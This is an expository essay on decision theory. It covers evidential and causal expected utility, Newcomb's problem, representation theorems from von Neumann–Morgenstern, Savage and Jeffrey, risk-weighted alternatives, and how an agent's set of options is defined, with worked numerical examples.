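# What a decision theory tells an agent to maximise: the definition of expected utility and the choice of options

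## What does it mean to say that a decision theory tells an agent what to maximise?

Decision theory studies how someone should choose when she cannot be sure what her choices will lead to. Thoma's *Decision Theory* describes applications ranging from consumer demand and insurance to voting and judicial decisions. Philosophers mostly treat it as a theory of practical rationality, which explains what makes a choice sensible given what the chooser believes and wants. Its standard answer is that a rational agent maximises expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, or fitting means to ends, though one with serious challengers.

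The instruction "maximise expected utility" is incomplete. Two people can both follow it, agree on all the facts, want exactly the same thing, and calculate correctly, yet still choose differently. This is possible because "expected utility" has more than one definition and the instruction doesn't specify which options to compare. This suggests that a decision theory is an answer to the question "maximise what, and over which alternatives?" On this view, it specifies the agent's goal but not how to achieve it.

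### An everyday choice

In Thoma's example, a person is wondering whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. Much depends on whether the boat is seaworthy, which she does not know. Her decision problem can be written as a small table.

| | Boat seaworthy | Boat not seaworthy | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live on the boat | 200 | 20 | 110 |
| Stay at home | 100 | 100 | 100 |

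The rows are her options, the mutually exclusive things she is choosing between. The columns are states, ways the world might be that matter to the choice. An option and a state together produce an outcome, such as a year afloat with storm damage. The number in each cell is the utility of that outcome, which measures how strongly she prefers it to the others. She also has a credence in each state, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. In Thoma's version, her credence that the boat is seaworthy is 0.5.

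An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. For the boat that comes to 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, against a certain 100 for staying at home, so she should go. In symbols, with Σ meaning "add up over all the states":

EU(A) = Σ P(S) u(A,S)

The recommendation depends on her credence p that the boat is seaworthy. The expected utility of sailing is 20 + 180p, which exceeds the 100 for staying at home only when p is above four ninths. A slightly more pessimistic sailor with the same utilities, but a credence below four ninths, should stay at home.

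An agent who maximises expected utility need not be selfish or care about money, since utility can measure any ends she has. Some philosophers would dispute this account of utility. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, accepts that rational choices maximise "a certain kind of probabilistic expectation of a certain kind of value", but argues that the value should be a kind of objective goodness and gives preference a lesser role. That disagreement is about the utility function u. The disagreements that matter here remain even when everyone agrees on u, so u can stay fixed.

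### The blanks in the instruction

Stripped of its particulars, the advice to the sailor has this form:

Choose the option A in the set O with the highest E(A).

Here O is the set of options and E is a rule that scores each one, but both are left unspecified. In *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, Pollock (2002) describes classical decision theory in much the same way, as ranking a set of alternative actions by a weighted average, and points out that the formula leaves open which type of probability to use for the weights. He also reports that some decision theorists regard the theory as abstract mathematics that gives no concrete advice until a second theory specifies what its "actions" are.

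The content of O can matter even in everyday choices. Pollock imagines an agent choosing between going to a film and staying in with a book. She can only get to the cinema by bus, and there is an even chance of a bus strike. Suppose the film is worth 10, the book 6, and an evening at a deserted bus stop 0. If the option is *going to the film*, it scores 10, because its expected utility averages only over cases in which she does go, and those exclude a strike. If the option is *trying to go to the film*, it scores 5, which is less than the book. Her beliefs and desires are the same in both calculations, and only the description of her option differs. Larger changes to O, such as replacing single acts with policies (rules that assign an act to each thing the agent might observe), matter a good deal in what follows.

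For E, the formula that served the sailor might seem good enough. It fails as soon as the choice bears on the states. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam and draws up this table:

| | Will pass | Won't pass |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying is better in both columns. If she assigns each column a probability and uses it for both rows, not studying has the higher expected utility whatever the probabilities are. This is clearly a mistake, because studying makes passing more likely. She needs weights that vary with the option, and the theories disagree about how they should vary.

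One proposal uses conditional probability. P(S|A), the probability of S given A, equals P(S and A) divided by P(A), and it measures how likely the agent should think S on the supposition of learning that she does A. Putting it into the average gives evidential expected utility:

V(A) = Σ P(S|A) u(A,S)

Suppose the student is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. Then V is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 for studying and 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6 for not studying, so she should study. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks options by V. Armendt credits this form of the principle to Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory and treats it as a version of the old idea that a rational agent picks the action with the greatest expected value.

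Conditional probabilities register evidence of every kind, however, including evidence that involves no influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of tossing a coin whose bias is unknown. If it lands heads, heads on the next toss becomes more probable, though the first toss does nothing to the second. Causal decision theory (CDT) aims to count only what an option brings about. Its simplest formula, which the philosopher David Lewis defended in 1981, uses states K that the agent cannot affect:

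U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A,K)

This quantity is causal expected utility. The weights no longer vary with the option. Fixed weights were a blunder in the student's reasoning because she can affect whether she passes, so "will pass" cannot serve as a K. Lewis's states are hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does. For the student, these hypotheses are that she would pass whether or not she studied, that she would pass only if she studied, and that she would fail regardless. Credences of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, respectively, fit the figures above. Studying then scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying scores 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.6.

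These are the same numbers that V produced. The agreement depends on the assumption that her decision to study is not evidence about which hypothesis is true. Something like that assumption usually holds, or fails too slightly to matter, so nobody has to choose between V and U. They differ enough to matter only when an option is good evidence for a state that it does nothing to produce.

### Newcomb's problem

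The physicist William Newcomb devised such a case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before she arrived, a predictor guessed which she would do. It put the million in the opaque box if it guessed that she would one-box, and left the box empty if it guessed that she would two-box. The boxes are now closed, and nothing she does will change what is in them. She knows all of this.

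| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let the predictor be 99% accurate, both about people who take one box and about people who take two, and let the agent's utility be simply the number of dollars she receives. Taking one box is then strong evidence that the million is there, and taking both is strong evidence that it isn't:

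V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An agent who maximises V takes one box, and the margin is enormous.

For U, the columns of the table are already states that she cannot affect. Let p be her credence that the million is in the opaque box:

U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

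Two-boxing comes out ahead by exactly $1,000, whatever the value of p. The difference is the same whether she is nearly certain that the box is full or nearly certain that it is empty, and it doesn't change if she revises that credence as she notices which way she is leaning. An agent who maximises U therefore takes both boxes.

The conflict arises even when the predictor is barely more accurate than a coin toss. If the predictor's accuracy is a, one-boxing has an evidential expected utility of $1,000,000 × a. Two-boxing has $1,001,000 × (1 − a) + $1,000 × a, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × a. V is therefore higher for one-boxing when $2,000,000 × a exceeds $1,001,000, which happens when the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. The threshold is this low because the million is so much larger than the thousand. If the transparent box held $500,000, the threshold would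 be 75%.

V is higher for one-boxing when the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than $1,000 divided by $1,000,000, or 0.001. The predictor's overall accuracy doesn't determine this difference. If 99% of people take one box, a predictor who guessed "one box" for everybody would be right 99% of the time, but an agent's choice would be no evidence about the contents, and V, like U, would be higher for taking both boxes.

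### One slogan, two quantities

The one-boxer and the two-boxer both maximise expected utility, but the one-boxer measures it by V and the two-boxer by U. They agree about the predictor, want only money, and have done the arithmetic correctly. Two-boxing is worth $979,000 less than one-boxing by V, but $1,000 more by U. Telling them to maximise expected utility therefore doesn't settle their disagreement unless we also specify which measure to use.

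Nozick presented Newcomb's problem as a clash between two principles. Expected-utility maximisation, on the standard formula, recommends taking one box. Dominance, the principle that an agent should take an option if it is better in every state, recommends taking both. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1981) start from the idea that a person weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if she performed each act. An average based on the answers is a kind of expected utility that agrees with dominance in Newcomb's problem. The clash is therefore between two kinds of expected utility, and the agent must settle which to maximise. Gibbard and Harper call them V, which measures how welcome the news of an act would be, and U, which measures how well the act promotes the agent's goals.

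Someone who adopts EDT or CDT stipulates what "expected utility" means in the instruction to maximise it. Someone who adopted a theory that ranked policies, or the outputs of algorithms, would also stipulate what belongs in the set of options, O.

A causal decision theorist may object that "stipulate" makes the definition sound like a convention. Gibbard and Harper argued that U is the quantity a rational agent ought to maximise, and defenders of EDT say much the same about V. The thesis is compatible with one definition being correct and the rest mistaken. It adds only that the parties are arguing about the definition, and that nobody can win the argument by pointing out that rational agents maximise expected utility. The more serious doubt is whether anything could then settle the argument, and the thesis alone does not show what could.

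A different doubt is whether the disagreement really lies in E. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents it differently: both camps can use the sailor's formula, with its unvarying weights, and disagree about which states may head the columns. EDT requires states that are probabilistically independent of the options, while CDT requires states that are causally independent of them. In Newcomb's problem the evidentialist can oblige by relabelling the columns:

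| | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The predictor is right with probability 0.99 whichever option the agent takes, so the same two weights apply to both rows. They again yield $990,000 and $11,000. Neither row is better in both columns, so the dominance argument no longer applies. The causalist will object that whether the predictor is right depends on what the agent now does, so these columns are no more legitimate than the student's "will pass". Each side accuses the other of the student's mistake. But the two presentations differ only in bookkeeping. A rule about which states are admissible is part of how the score is computed, so changing the rule changes E.

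The recipe also has to specify when to take the agent's credences as weights. The timing made no difference to U in Newcomb's problem, since p dropped out, but it matters in another case from the same textbook. A demon who predicts very well has filled two of three boxes, one red and one green, while the third is transparent and always holds £100. If the demon predicted red, the red box holds £120 and the green £130. If the demon predicted green, the red holds £90 and the green £70. If the demon predicted the transparent box, both hold £100. For an agent who begins with equal credence in the three predictions, red has the highest U, at about £103 against £100 for each of the others. But once she inclines towards red, she should expect that the demon predicted red, and then green looks better, at nearly £130. If she then inclines towards green, she should expect that the demon predicted green,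 which makes green the worst of the three. "Maximise U" therefore does not single out a box unless we specify which of her successive credences to use. V avoids this problem because it evaluates each option on the supposition that she takes it. With a nearly infallible demon, V is about £120 for red, about £70 for green and £100 for the transparent box, and these values stay the same as her inclination changes.

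### A target and a way of hitting it

All of this concerns what an agent should aim at. People often expect a decision theory to provide a method instead, one that takes a description of the situation and returns a choice. The LessWrong Wiki's *Decision theory*, a reference page from an online community long interested in the subject, defines the field as the study of "principles and algorithms for making correct decisions". It is easy to mistake the principles for algorithms because the formulas for V and U look like something one could type into a spreadsheet.

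Decision theories would be nearly useless as algorithms. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory made tables like the sailor's standard, wanted the states to cover everything that might be relevant to the agent and the outcomes to cover everything that might happen to her. Thoma points out that the sailor's table falls far short of this. Besides storm damage, the sailor cares whether she will have enough money for the year, and exactly how much, and every such difference multiplies the rows and columns. Savage called the full version a "grand world" problem, and no human being has ever solved one. People solve coarse "small world" versions instead. The philosopher James Joyce holds that an agent is rational to rely on a small version to the extent that she is justified in believing that the full one would give the same answer. That standard makes sense only if the full calculation can define the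 right answer without anybody performing it.

A criterion of rightness is a statement of what makes a choice rational, whether or not anyone consults it when choosing. A decision procedure is the process an agent follows when she chooses. "A choice is rational if and only if no alternative has a higher V" is a criterion, while drawing up a table, asking a friend who knows boats, and tossing a coin are procedures. If the sailor asks the friend and goes to sea without ever thinking about probability, her choice can still satisfy the criterion. Thoma adds that expected utility theory might be a good account of what makes choices rational but a bad guide for people to follow, if most of them are poor at estimating expected utilities and do better with simple rules of thumb.

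## Why maximise expected utility, and do the arguments say which kind?

A criterion of rightness needs a defence. If going to sea has the higher expected utility but the sailor stays at home, in what sense has she made a mistake? The answer depends on what utility is, and decision theorists disagree about that.

### Two readings of utility

Realists take utility to be a psychological quantity that exists whether or not anybody calculates with it. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill took it to be pleasure. Thoma points out that a theory of rationality built on pleasure would make true altruism irrational, because an agent who must maximise her own expected pleasure could not rationally give some of it up for another person. Realists now usually hold that utility measures strength of desire, which leaves room for altruism because a person can strongly desire somebody else's happiness. On this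 reading, "maximise expected utility" is advice about how to achieve the ends set by an agent's desires. The option with the highest expected utility is the one she should expect to serve those ends best. She can try to maximise and fail, and an observer who knew her desires and credences could tell that she had failed.

Constructivists start from an agent's preferences, or her ranking of prospects. If that ranking is coherent in certain ways, we can assign numbers to outcomes so that the options she ranks higher always have the higher expectation. Utility is just those numbers. Richard Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory: A Formal Philosophical Introduction*, warns that such a function only describes an agent's preferences numerically, and that its existence doesn't explain or justify them. Trying to maximise expected utility therefore adds no aim beyond acting on one's preferences. An agent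 who acts on coherent preferences already maximises it, and if her preferences are incoherent, she has no utility function to maximise. As Thoma explains, constructivists therefore tend to advise agents instead to have preferences that an expected utility function could represent, which is advice about the coherence of their ends.

The idea that a decision theory states what an agent is trying to maximise fits best with the realist reading. A constructivist can accept it only in an as-if sense, in which EDT and CDT describe two patterns that coherent preferences might fit. A single choice may fit both. For example, someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem may be maximising U while believing that her choice is excellent evidence about what is in the opaque box, or maximising V while believing that it is no evidence. A realist can ask which of these she believes, but a constructivist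 has to look for further preferences that would distinguish the two, such as her willingness to make various bets about the box.

### Averages and estimates

The simplest defence of the formula is that people who maximise expected utility do better in the long run. If the sailor faced the same choice every year for a thousand years, with an even chance each year that the boat is sound, then by the law of large numbers her average at sea would settle near 110, while staying at home would yield 100 every year. But she has only one year. The argument also works only if units of utility really accumulate from one year to the next, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it lost favour along with realism about utility.

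A realist who likes the argument still has to decide which average to take. Suppose that thousands of people face Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is 99% accurate about both kinds of chooser. The average winnings approach $990,000 for one-boxers and $11,000 for two-boxers, which are the two values of V. But with the same contents in the boxes, each person would get $1,000 more by taking both than by taking one, which is the difference in U. Both sets of figures are correct, so a defender of long-run averages has to explain which comparison a chooser should care about.

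Thoma reports another argument, by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, that also covers choices made only once. If utility captures everything the agent cares about, then under uncertainty she should follow her best estimate of how much of it she will get. Results proved by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti support using an expectation as that estimate. If she uses some other weighted sum, some expectation would have been closer to the truth whatever happened. This is a good reason for averaging by probability, but "how much utility she will get if she takes one box" is ambiguous. It can mean the amount she should expect on learning that she takes one box, for which the best estimate is V, or the amount that taking one box would bring her, for which the best estimate is U.

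### Probabilities supplied in advance

Most of the later arguments rest on representation theorems, which show that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, called axioms, then some expected utility function represents them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published one of the first in 1944. Their theorem is about preferences between lotteries, which assign a stated probability to each of several outcomes.

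The argument uses four axioms. Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A. Continuity means that if B lies between A and C in her ranking, she is indifferent between B and some lottery over A and C. Independence means that mixing the same third prize into two lotteries, with the same probability, doesn't change her preference between them.

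Continuity lets us assign numbers to utilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2025), someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, the utility of Bangkok is the chance of Cardiff at which she is indifferent between a definite trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If that chance is three quarters, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. Because the choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful. A common objection to Continuity is that no chance of death, however small, is worth accepting for $10. *Decision Theory* replies that the same people would accept a small risk of death by crossing a street to pick up a $10 bill.

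The four axioms don't determine the probabilities in a lottery. To apply the theorem to Newcomb's problem, an agent first has to write each option as a lottery. An evidentialist writes taking one box as a 0.99 chance of $1,000,000, and taking both boxes as a 0.01 chance of $1,001,000 and a 0.99 chance of $1,000. A causalist uses the same probability p of a full box in both lotteries. The two can have the same utility function and satisfy all four axioms, because the axioms constrain only how an agent ranks lotteries, and the two disagree about which lottery each option is.

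### Probabilities drawn from preferences

Savage's theorem of 1954 does not require stated probabilities. Savage treated options as functions that assign an outcome to each state, and he derived both the agent's credences and her utilities from her preferences among these options. For example, if she would rather receive a prize if a coin lands heads than receive the same prize if it lands tails, she must think heads more likely.

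Savage too assumed a complete and transitive ranking. His other main axiom is the sure-thing principle. In Thoma's version, if one option is at least as good as another given that an event occurs, and also given that it doesn't, then it is at least as good overall. The remaining axioms mostly serve to make the agent's credences recoverable from her preferences. Her ranking of outcomes must not depend on the state in which they occur, and the size of a prize must not affect which event she would rather stake it on. She must not be indifferent to everything. The states must also divide finely enough that adding a terrible outcome in some sufficiently improbable event would not reverse a preference. Savage proved that anyone who meets these conditions ranks options by the sum of P(S)u(A,S), where the credences P(S) are unique and do not vary with the option.

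The sure-thing principle permits exactly the reasoning by which the student decided not to study. The principle is reasonable only if the states are independent of the options, so Savage's framework requires tables that meet this condition. The encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* takes the independence to be probabilistic, while Bradley first lists causal independence among Savage's conditions and shortly afterwards refers to probabilistic independence. The difference rarely matters, and both kinds of independence fail in the student's case.

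In Newcomb's problem, the recommendation depends on whether the states must be causally or probabilistically independent of the acts, because each requirement calls for a different table. If causal independence is enough, the columns can be "full" and "empty", and the sure-thing principle recommends taking both boxes. Lewis showed that with a suitable choice of states Savage's theory is a form of CDT. If the independence has to be probabilistic, the columns must be "predictor right" and "predictor wrong", and the same axioms recommend taking one box. The choice between causal and evidential decision theory is therefore made when the table is drawn up, before the axioms are applied.

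The encyclopedia identifies a further difficulty, which is worst for constructivists. Suppose a smoker is deciding whether to quit. Smoking affects how long she will live, so Savage could not have used the natural method of distinguishing states by her lifespan. He would have needed states that describe how her body is disposed to react to smoking. To know that these states are probabilistically independent of her options, we must already know something about her credences, which the theorem was meant to derive from her preferences.

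### Conditional probabilities throughout

Richard Jeffrey's theory needs no such tables. He treated acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions, meaning things that can be true or false, and let a single preference ranking cover all of them. A proposition is as desirable as the average of the ways in which it could come true, weighted by how probable each way is given the proposition:

Des(A) = Σ P(Aᵢ|A) Des(Aᵢ)

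Here the Aᵢ are mutually exclusive ways for A to be true, such as "I take one box and the million is there" and "I take one box and it isn't". When A is an option, Des(A) is its evidential expected utility, V(A).

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding representation theorem in the 1960s. Besides completeness, transitivity and continuity, it uses two distinctive axioms, Averaging and Impartiality. Under Averaging, if two propositions exclude each other, the proposition that one or the other is true can't be better than both or worse than both. Impartiality provides a test of whether an agent regards two equally desirable, mutually exclusive propositions as equally probable. Each is joined by "or" to the same third proposition, which is incompatible with both and better or worse than they are. If the agent is indifferent between the two results, she must regard the original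 pair as equally probable, so she should remain indifferent whatever third proposition is used. Jeffrey acknowledged that this axiom "is there because we need it".

Since the weights are conditional probabilities, an agent who satisfies these axioms and acts on her ranking maximises V, as EDT recommends. But the ranking covers the weather and lottery results as well as her own acts, and Jeffrey interpreted an act's place in it as "news value", a measure of how much she would appreciate the news that the act is performed. A causalist can accept all the axioms as a description of how welcome various pieces of news would be, agree that news of taking one box is more welcome, and still take both. An argument from the theorem to EDT therefore needs the further premise that an agent should choose among her acts by their news value, which does not follow from the axioms. Jeffrey himself later supplemented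 his formula with another condition that allowed him to recommend two-boxing.

Bolker's theorem also determines less than Savage's. The same preferences can fit one probability function on which proposition A is more likely than proposition B and another on which B is more likely than A. This need not trouble realists, who think credences are real mental states that preferences only help to reveal. It is more of a concern for constructivists, because the weights in V may then have no determinate values.

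James Joyce's response in 1999 was to add axioms about belief. He supplemented preferences with a relation of one proposition's being more likely than another, which was enough to give unique credences and a utility function that is fixed apart from its zero and unit. According to Thoma, he was also the first to show that the evidential and causal interpretations are both instances of one more general theory. Its formula has the form

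EU(A) = Σ P_A(S) u(A,S)

where P_A(S) is the probability of S on the supposition that the agent does A. If the supposition is evidential, P_A(S) is the ordinary conditional probability P(S|A). If it is causal, P_A(S) reflects what A would bring about. In Newcomb's problem the evidential probability of a full box is 0.99 on the supposition of one-boxing and 0.01 on the supposition of two-boxing, while the causal probability is p on both.

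This is the clearest evidence that a representation theorem won't settle the dispute. Axioms that both kinds of supposition satisfy cannot favour either. Someone could add an axiom that only one of them satisfies, but defenders of the other would reject it for the same reason they reject the theory.

### Arguments from sequences of choices

A common argument for the axioms is that people who violate them will make a series of choices that leaves them worse off by their own standards. The best-known case is the money pump. A traveller might like Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, and Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, yet strictly prefer Amsterdam to Cardiff. If she has a ticket to Amsterdam, she will swap it for Bangkok, swap that for Cardiff, and then pay, say, $10 to swap Cardiff for Amsterdam. She then has her original ticket back and is $10 poorer. This could not have happened if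 her preferences were transitive.

The money pump gives us no reason to choose between V and U. Each assigns a single number to every option, given the agent's credences at the time, so neither can produce the cyclic preferences that a money pump exploits.

A more elaborate argument supports Independence and the sure-thing principle. Both axioms conflict with preferences that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Somebody will draw one of a hundred tickets, and the agent chooses first between C and D, then between G and H:

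| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| G | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| H | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

Many people choose D, because it makes them rich for certain, and G, because the chances are poor either way and they may as well try for the larger prize. No utility function fits both choices. For D to have a higher expected utility than C, 0.11 × u($1 million) must exceed 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0). For G to have a higher expected utility than H, the inequality must be reversed.

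Suppose the agent learns, before she chooses, whether the ticket is one of the first 89. If it isn't, she faces the same decision in both problems: $1 million for certain, or ten chances in eleven of $5 million. If she treats this as a new decision, she will presumably choose the same way in both, so in one of them she will go against what she preferred at the outset. If she foresees this, she might pay not to receive the information, or pay to restrict her own later choice. The economist Peter Hammond and the philosopher Edward McClennen generalised the point. Given some technical assumptions, McClennen derived expected utility theory from three principles. An agent should choose within a sequence as she would if she had to pick a complete plan at the start, treat whatever remains of a sequence as a new problem, and make no plan that she can foresee she won't carry out.

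In the Allais problem, her choice neither influences which ticket is drawn nor gives her any evidence about it, so V and U are equal for every option. If we replace the draw with a prediction of her choice, we again have to decide what probability to give each branch of the sequence, and McClennen's three principles include no rule for that.

These arguments do bear on something else that "maximise expected utility" leaves unspecified, the set of options. An agent who picks a complete plan compares different options from an agent who treats each stage as a new problem. Thoma notes that many advocates of alternatives to expected utility theory give up the principle that an agent should treat the rest of a decision problem as a new one. An agent can then be "resolute", carrying out the plan she made at the start even when she would not choose its later steps afresh. Others question the principle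 that an agent should choose as if she were picking a complete plan, and allow that the order in which choices and information arrive can sometimes matter.

### Giving up the average

Some philosophers think Allais's subjects made no mistake. In expected utility theory, people are cautious about money because an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. If an agent's utility is the square root of her wealth and she has $100, she will refuse an even chance of losing it all or gaining $125, since 0.5 × √0 + 0.5 × √225 = 7.5, which is less than √100 = 10. But Matthew Rabin and Richard Thaler showed that this explanation has strange results. An expected utility maximiser who always turns down an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11 would also turn down any even chance of losing $100, however much she stood to win.

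The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, published in 2013, allows an agent to care about the overall shape of a gamble as well as the value of each outcome. For a gamble with two outcomes, the calculation starts from the worse one and adds the improvement that the better one would represent, multiplied by a function r of its probability p:

u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

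If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might instead have r(p) = p². For her, an even chance of 100 units of utility or nothing has an expected utility of 50 but a risk-weighted value of 0.25 × 100 = 25, so she would rather have 30 units for certain. These are units of utility, so they already allow for the declining value of money. The same function accounts for the Allais choices of D over C and G over H. Let $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. C is then worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, slightly less than D, which is worth 1. G is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, more than H, which is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121. An ordinary expected utility maximiser with these utilities would choose C and G.

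Philosophers disagree about whether such preferences are rational, and the dynamic arguments are the main case against them. Either way, evidentialists and causalists still disagree about which probabilities to use. With evidential probabilities and r(p) = p², taking one box in Newcomb's problem is worth 0.99² × $1,000,000 = $980,100, and taking both is worth $1,000 + 0.01² × $1,000,000 = $1,100. With causal probabilities, taking both is still better by exactly $1,000.

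### Expected goodness

Wedgwood agrees that an agent should maximise an expected value, but he objects to using utility as that value. He thinks its defenders have no adequate account of the preferences it is meant to represent. If preferring something means liking it more, then rational people's preferences conflict all the time. Someone may enjoy a friend's company because he is witty and dislike it because he is callous. If preferring something means choosing it, then preferences vary with what else is available. Suppose someone finds neither a career in the army nor one in the church better than the other, but does not find them exactly equal either. If these are her only options, she can rationally choose either. If she is also offered the army job with $500 more pay, she can no longer rationally choose the original army job, but she can still choose the church. She now "prefers" the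 church to the original army job, which she did not before, and no utility function that gives each career a fixed number can represent that change.

The remaining possibility is that preferring one thing to another means judging it better or, under uncertainty, expecting more goodness from it. Preferences of this kind do satisfy the coherence axioms. But then, Wedgwood argues, the expectation of goodness guides the agent, and talk of preference and utility is redundant. He concludes that a rational choice maximises expected "choiceworthiness", a special kind of goodness.

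Wedgwood admits that choiceworthiness must be a special kind of value. With any ordinary good, it seems reasonable to take 100 units for certain over an even chance of 0 or 201, but with choiceworthiness that has to be a mistake. This makes it look somewhat like the constructivist's utility, a quantity defined by its role in the theory, although Wedgwood would insist that it measures how good an option is, not how the agent ranks it. His proposal also doesn't settle which probabilities to use. In a note he sets aside the difference between the causal and evidential formulas as irrelevant to his purpose. On his view of the careers example, the church is more choiceworthy than the original army job when the better-paid army job is available, but not otherwise, so an option's score can depend on which other options are in the set.

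## What are the options being compared?

An agent can reverse her choice by listing her options differently, even if her beliefs, her desires and the formula for expected utility stay the same. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, discusses Professor Procrastinate, an academic invited to write for a prestigious volume. It would be best to accept and write the article, second best to decline, and worst to accept and never write it, which would anger the editors. She is able to write the article, but she believes that if she accepts she will probably put it off forever.

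Let the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 0 and 5, and let her be 90% confident that she won't write if she accepts. Suppose her options are accepting and declining:

V(accept) = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1

V(decline) = 5

Now suppose her options are accepting and writing, accepting and not writing, and declining:

V(accept and write) = 10

V(accept and not write) = 0

V(decline) = 5

She maximises expected utility by declining if her options are those on the first list, and by accepting if they are those on the second. U gives the same figures as V, provided that accepting is no evidence about whether she would write, so the reversal doesn't depend on the dispute between EDT and CDT. The options on each list are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, and she is able to take any of them. As Portmore puts it in *What Are Our Options?*, which option is best depends on how broadly or narrowly we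 construe options.

The formula for V doesn't help in choosing the list of options, because it can assign a value to any proposition. Hedden's example is the proposition that somebody discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. Since nobody can bring this about, nobody ought to, even though it has a very high V.

### Acts an agent can perform

One remedy is to restrict options to things the agent can do. Hedden quotes Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". This excludes the cure for cancer, but on a simple reading of "power" it still counts too many propositions as options.

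In Pollock's film-goer example, the score for going to the film took no account of a possible bus strike. The same problem can arise even when nothing actually stands in the agent's way. In Hedden's example, a hiker called Jane comes to a raging creek. She is able to ford it, and getting across would be better than looking for an easier crossing or turning back, but she seriously doubts that she can. V(ford the creek) leaves out the possibility that she tries and fails, however likely she thinks it is. If fording is one of her options, she ought to ford, which seems wrong given her doubts.

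Schwarz (2020) shows in *Objects of Choice* that the causal formula has the same defect. Someone finds a blueberry but thinks it might be a poisonous tutsan berry. The probability of poisoning is close to zero on either the evidential or the causal supposition that she eats a blueberry. "Eat a blueberry" could therefore score highest even if she is almost sure that the berry is poisonous.

Hedden also imagines a twin of Jane's who has exactly the same beliefs and desires but can't ford the creek. If options are whatever an agent can do, Jane ought to ford it and her twin ought to do something else, although neither can tell which of the two she is. If options are whatever an agent believes she can do, the twins have the same options, but the theory can require an agent to do something impossible. If options are whatever an agent knows she can do, the twins' options can differ again, because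 Jane might know that she can ford the creek while her twin falsely believes it. Hedden draws three conditions from these failures. An agent must be able to carry out each of her options, she must believe that she can, and anyone with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options.

Schwarz objects that Hedden wrongly attributes the simple definition to Jeffrey and Lewis. Jeffrey later defined an option, to a first approximation, as a sentence that the agent "can be sure is true, if he wishes it to be true". Hedden also quotes this definition, and it supports Schwarz's objection. Jane can't be sure that she will get across just by wishing to, so on this definition fording the creek was not one of her options.

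Schwarz develops the idea into a test. An option must be something the agent could rationally become certain of merely by deciding. This is more demanding than requiring her to be certain that she can do it. Suppose an agent can eat either of two berries, and knows that one is a blueberry and the other a tutsan berry, but not which is which. She can be certain that some decision open to her would lead to her eating the blueberry. But no decision would make her certain that she was about to eat it, so eating the blueberry isn't an option.

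### Decisions, attempts and motor commands

Very little passes this test. Even raising an arm might fail, if the agent's muscles have just stopped working. Hedden therefore identifies an agent's options at a given time with the decisions she can make then. Jane can decide to ford the creek, and the score for deciding includes the chance that she fails. Professor Procrastinate now has only one list of options, all of them decisions. Because she believes that she wouldn't carry out a decision to accept and write, that decision is either impossible for her or a poor option, so she ought to decide to decline.

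The change also matters when a decision has consequences of its own. Hedden describes someone who would rather stay at home than go to church, but who believes that God punishes people who decide to miss church and spares those who oversleep. Suppose staying at home is worth 10, church 5 and the punishment −100, and she thinks that if she stays at home, there is only a 2% chance that she will have decided to. Then V(stay at home) = 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 8, which is more than 5. But deciding to stay at home is worth 10 − 100 = −90. Staying at home gets the higher value only because she assumes that she probably won't have decided to do it, and she can't rely on that assumption if her options are decisions.

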